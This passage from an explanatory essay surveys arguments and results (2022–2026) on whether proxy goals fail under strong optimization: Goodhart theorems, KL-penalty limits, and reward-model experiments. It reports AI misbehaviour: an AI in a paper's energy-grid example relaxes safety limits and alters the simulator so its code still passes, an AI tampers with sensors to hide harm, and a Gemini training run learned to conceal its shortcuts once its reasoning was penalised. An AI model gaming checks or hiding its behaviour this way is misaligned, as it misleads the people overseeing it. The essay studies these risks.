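The imaginary Yudkowsky answers that evolution spent a very long time building people to care for their relatives. Turner replies that this explains where the care came from, but not how it could survive strong optimization if imperfect care can't. Turner's reply is fair, but it helps developers only if they can learn how the care works and build something like it.

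Another answer in the dialogue is that people don't search hard enough to produce the worst effects. Turner complained that nobody had said how powerful a search would have to be. Still, the answer follows from Yudkowsky's argument, since an error that does no harm among ten options can decide the outcome among a million. A brother who considers only a handful of plans is therefore a weak test of that argument.

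Readers also objected that Turner was relying on introspection when he expressed confidence that he would notice if he drifted away from what his brother wanted. One pointed out that whatever would warn him also relies on a proxy for his brother's wishes and could fail in the same places, and added that people's childhood beliefs about their future selves often turn out to be wrong. Another reader thought that a medieval person with unlimited power would probably have forced some religious or political ideal on the people they loved. In this reader's view, modern people care for each other better because the people being cared for were able to push back for generations.

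Another possibility is that the brother's care has exactly the right target, which would mean he is not a counterexample. One reader suggested that a person can simply care about whatever someone else wants and correct their mistakes as they learn more. In Yudkowsky's terms, the target T would then equal V even though the current estimate U was full of errors. That would be encouraging, because "whatever my brother wants" is a much simpler target than a full list of what he wants.

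Turner agreed that if he rated an astronomical number of plans for improving himself, the optimizer's curse would apply, so the highest-rated plan would not be the best and might be worse than doing nothing. But he said he wouldn't decide this way, because he knows it is a bad method. In a later essay he compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever his mother would *judge* to be hard work, so he gains by fooling her. The other cares about working hard. He thinks of a few plans and picks a good one, and he has no reason to look for plans that would fool his own judgement. Turner urged researchers to stop designing AIs that search for the highest-rated plan.

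Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that an AI with good values would avoid the problem, but he asked how the mother had instilled them. She might get a child who values doing challenging things and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because if the plans are any good, some process must have selected them strongly, and it could have selected for the wrong thing. Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. Shah had not claimed that they do, but he thought some imperfections would be fatal, as when an AI that was supposed to value diamonds learns to value pictures of diamonds.

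Turner's proposal would remove the danger of an AI that looks for mistakes in its own scoring, but people could still train it towards the wrong thing. He has since called the presentation of the essay about his brother "somewhat confused", though he published an edited version.

### Differences between people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the comparison with people in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, an essay from January 2024. If tiny errors in values are fatal under extreme optimization, the differences between people should be fatal too. Yudkowsky thinks a future would be nearly worthless if it consisted of one endlessly repeated experience, or if people lived in simulations with no contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such futures. By a strict standard, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a machine that turns the universe into paperclips.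 Classical and negative utilitarians agree about a great deal in ordinary life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty. Even a person slightly changed by reading a book might become a threat to their earlier self.

One response is to accept that people are a danger to each other. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) presents this as a separate reason to worry about AI, because AI might give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider a catastrophe. It also mentions the counterargument that people might largely agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

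Or one can conclude that the strict standard is wrong. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do far better than paperclips, even with that much power. If he is right, the comparison counts against the claim that values have to match exactly, and in favor of Grace and Turner. This conclusion seems more believable, but it rests on a guess, since nobody has ever had unlimited power. It also doesn't show that an AI's values would fall within the range of human values. An AI that is satisfied with faked sensor readings, for example, would fall outside that range.

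Carlsmith also concluded that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent takes control of everything and then optimizes as hard as it can. People with different values can live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep them from depending on what their neighbors would do as dictators. He still thought values mattered, because AI could upset the balance of power. Having many AIs instead of one would do little to help if none of them cared about people and people had too little power to protect themselves.

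## Proofs and experiments from 2023 to 2026 on when a proxy fails

Yudkowsky had admitted that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about them. Each theorem relies on an assumption about where U goes wrong, and how far it applies to real AI depends mostly on whether that assumption is realistic.

### Rare but very large errors

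In 2023, the researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied the simplest version of the problem, regressional Goodhart. In their model

$$U = V + X$$

where X is a random error that is independent of V. A harder search turns up outcomes with a higher U, and what people get depends on how much of that U is V.

Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier model with normal errors, V then makes up half of a high U on average, so optimizing for U also raises V. Extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that, when U is 10, a V of 5 with an X of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a V of 0 with an X of 10.

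This changes if X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom while V stays normal, a U of 10 is much more likely to come from one extreme error than from fairly high values of both X and V. The expected V peaks at about 1, when U is between 3 and 4, then falls to about 0.4 at a U of 10 and about 0.04 at a U of 100.

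In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as U grows without limit, the expected V returns to the average it would have without optimization. If X has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit too. A heavy-tailed X also does little harm if V has a sufficiently heavier tail, because very high scores then come almost entirely from V.

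Readers objected to the assumption that X is independent of V. For example, a good judge can usually assess a research proposal, but perhaps not one written by a superhuman manipulator. U then misjudges particular options, and a strong search finds them. Kwa replied that he and Thomas had set out to model regressional Goodhart, and that he thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

He also gave a counterexample to show how much it matters that the error is independent of V. Suppose V is standard normal, and X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise, so that U equals V outside that band. If the error had the same standard deviation everywhere, a U of 100 would imply an expected V of 20. In the counterexample, nearly all outcomes with a very high U come from the noisy band, so the expected V can't rise above about 1. (The paper gives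 the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outcomes at the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a given U.) Removing the errors from about a third of outcomes makes optimization far less useful, because the remaining errors are all on mediocre outcomes.

### Keeping an AI close to its starting point

The penalty that discourages a language model from moving far from its starting version is usually based on KL divergence, a measure of how much the two versions' behaviour differs. Developers hope the penalty keeps the model where U is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that if U has a heavy tail, a policy (way of behaving) can achieve an arbitrarily high average U while its KL divergence from the starting version stays arbitrarily close to zero.

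For example, suppose the starting model's answers have a U above t with probability 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has a U above 1,000. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average U rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with a U above a million once in 100,000 times, its average U again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Since the model hardly changes, its average V stays about the same unless V is also heavy-tailed. If U were standard normal, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

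The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training was more likely to find other policies, for which both U and the KL divergence keep growing. A penalty on chi-squared divergence, which would be about 100,000 in the first example above, could also rule out such policies. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved in 2025 that limiting this divergence bounds how far U can exceed V if the two correlate under the starting model.

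Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 random strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked normal, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chat model that gave the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed a much larger error.

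These measurements are evidence against the heavy-tail problem in models of that kind. They do not show that the errors are independent of V, and Kwa and colleagues thought the errors probably were not independent.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Another approach is to ask how much people would have to tell an AI about V. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an AI that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed U, which scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about.

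Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that runs on an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, and people will probably get almost nothing they value. They set a threshold for V between these two results and call anything below it catastrophic.

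Let τ be the threshold and b the baseline, roughly the V that people could expect from an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about. This is the probability that a capable AI could produce that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If the expected V is at least τ, then U must contain at least this many bits of information about V:

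$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\tau\log_2\frac{\tau}{b}+(1-\tau)\log_2\frac{1-\tau}{1-b}\right]$$

The bracketed term is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. It is multiplied by 1/p because the AI may be unable to produce that outcome and so needs a list of alternatives. If the AI can produce only one outcome in a million, it has to go through about a million safe ones to find one it can produce.

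Marklund and colleagues give no complete numerical example, but one is easy to calculate. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket is 2.33 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. Most text contains much less information about V than its file size, but supplying this amount still seems possible. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

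Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The bracket gets that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem therefore shows what the required information depends on, but supporting the claim that it is "prohibitively large" also requires an estimate of how rare safe outcomes are and how hard they are to attain.

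It also requires the values of different outcomes to be independent. If they are, learning that one future is good gives no information about another that differs by a single grain of sand. Real value learning relies on similar outcomes having similar values, which is why Grace thought a system could learn from examples without being told everything.

Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups that each have a single value, independent of the other groups' values. The same bound holds, with p now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. If so, an AI that can't reach one outcome in a group can't reach the others either.

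But grouping similar outcomes greatly lowers the minimum if they are attainable in *different* environments. Suppose each group contains a thousand outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The AI can then reach some member of a given group in about one environment in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. For a group as broad as "people are healthy and free", the minimum could be a few bits. Whether a safe U is feasible in this model thus depends largely on how well knowledge of human values generalizes, as it did in the argument between Grace and her critics.

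Marklund and colleagues also proved that limited optimization can help. If some of the harmless default policies are better than others, then no matter how few bits U contains about V, some choice of U and level of optimization pressure gives people more V than those policies do on average. The theorem doesn't show how much more, or how to find the right level. It supports the idea behind quantilizers, that a flawed U can still be useful to an AI that doesn't optimize it too strongly.

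The theorem about information also assumes that people choose U before the AI learns about its environment. In one of the paper's examples, an AI runs the software for an energy grid, and U rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. The AI relaxes the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. People could correct U if they noticed this in time. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as one way around their result, but they have not proved that it would work.

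### A thin spike on the worst outcome

An AI could know a great deal about V and still have one disastrous misconception about it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how closely U has to match V to rule out such a misconception.

Their simplest example is a railway junction where an AI sets two switches. The true value V is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The proxy U equals V for the first three outcomes but is 1 for the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and even if U equaled V for all but one of them, an AI maximizing U could still choose the worst.

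The result is less bleak if people regard many outcomes as perfect. If a tenth of all outcomes deserve the highest possible score, U has to score more than a tenth of all outcomes incorrectly before it can be fully catastrophic in this model. Otherwise some perfect outcome keeps its top score, and an AI that maximizes U might choose it.

Cross and colleagues considered a continuous world in which the proxy U can differ from the true value V by more than a small tolerance only in a small fraction of states. They proved that however small the tolerance and the fraction are, some U meets this condition and yet maximizing it leads to the worst state. They constructed such a U by adding a thin spike to V at its lowest point, high enough to be the maximum of U.

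Suppose, for instance, that the possible states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and V is the number itself. Let U be 0.99 times V almost everywhere, except that within a millionth of 0 it rises to 1. A thousand random tests would miss the spike 99.9% of the time. A strong enough optimizer would end up at 0, where V is lowest.

We can calculate how strong the optimization has to be for one of the paper's optimizers, which multiplies the probability of each state by e^(kU), where k is the optimization pressure. If all states start out equally likely, the average V is about 0.98 when k is 1,000. When k is 2,000, the optimizer is almost certainly on the spike and the average V is 0.002. People would see more optimization bring better results up to a point, followed by the kind of sudden failure that *Embedded Agency* warned about.

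This is consistent with the proof that people lose at most 2ε when U is within ε of V in every state, because the spike lies in the small fraction of states where U may be wrong by any amount. No amount of testing on average cases can show that U is within ε of V in every state, as the proof requires.

Cross and colleagues showed only that a catastrophic U exists, not that training is likely to produce one. They called their construction "not particularly natural" and expected most natural proxies to be well aligned if the match was close. A random error would be unlikely to fall on the worst state, but some errors aren't random. In Jenner and Treutlein's example of an AI that tampers with the sensors, U is high because the AI has hidden how bad things are. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophic U would require a theory of which errors training tends to produce, and Cross and colleagues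 don't have one.

They also studied a U that includes everything people value but weighs it wrongly, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features doesn't cover. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Such a U always leads to a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, so the damage depends on how bad the worst of these states is. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the worst such state has a V of about 4.25, compared with 6.64 for the best possible state and 0 for the worst possible, so wrong weights can do a lot of harm but can't lead to the worst outcome.

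The word "catastrophic" means something different in each of these papers. For Kwa and colleagues, it means that optimization gains no V over the starting model, which may be tolerable. One reader worried that a developer could take this as proof that pushing ahead does no harm. Kwa answered that the term was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill when it learns another. For Marklund and colleagues, it means that V falls below a threshold that is worse than leaving things alone. Cross and colleagues use the word without a qualifier only when *every* optimizer ends up at the lowest possible V. The heavy-tail theorem does not support the claim that optimization would ruin the world, because its assumption of independence rules out harm on average.

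### Proxies in trained models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran an influential experiment on this in 2022. They needed a V they could measure, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgements. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used each one as U. Then they optimized a language model's answers for U, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest U or by reinforcement learning.

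As optimization pressure increased, V rose, reached a peak and then fell, while U kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in V:

$$V_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad V_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. On the first curve, V peaks at a distance of α/(2β). If the curve continued to hold, V would return to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher peaks. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the V achieved at a given distance.

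Kwa and colleagues noted that V should have kept rising if the errors were independent, because the reward models they tested had light tails. They suspected that the errors depend on V, so that a search for high-error answers also finds features that people dislike. If they are right, the readers who objected to assuming independence were right about trained models too. V eventually fell under harder optimization, as Worley had predicted, but moderate optimization helped and better proxies helped more, which is consistent with Grace's view. The experiment is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and its V was only a model's score.

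A more recent case involves a proxy for good behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about the experiment, a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, and the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable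 run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

The penalty made the model's reasoning look more honest but made the behaviour harder to see, which is what Worley feared would happen when people check an AI by a proxy. Google discovered the problem by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, and gives the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. People who expect gradual progress can therefore cite it as a proxy failure that developers caught and learned from. But catching it depended on having the solutions as a second source of evidence, and a more capable model might hide its shortcuts there too.

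Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

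This fits Marks's view that a U can be good enough for an AI of a given capability, and the proof by Marklund and colleagues that limited optimization can be beneficial. But if the risk is low because the models have limited capability, it grows as they improve. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among the limitations of its argument.

AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the time people have to find and correct errors in U, which is the part of Worley's argument that his post did not defend. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development.
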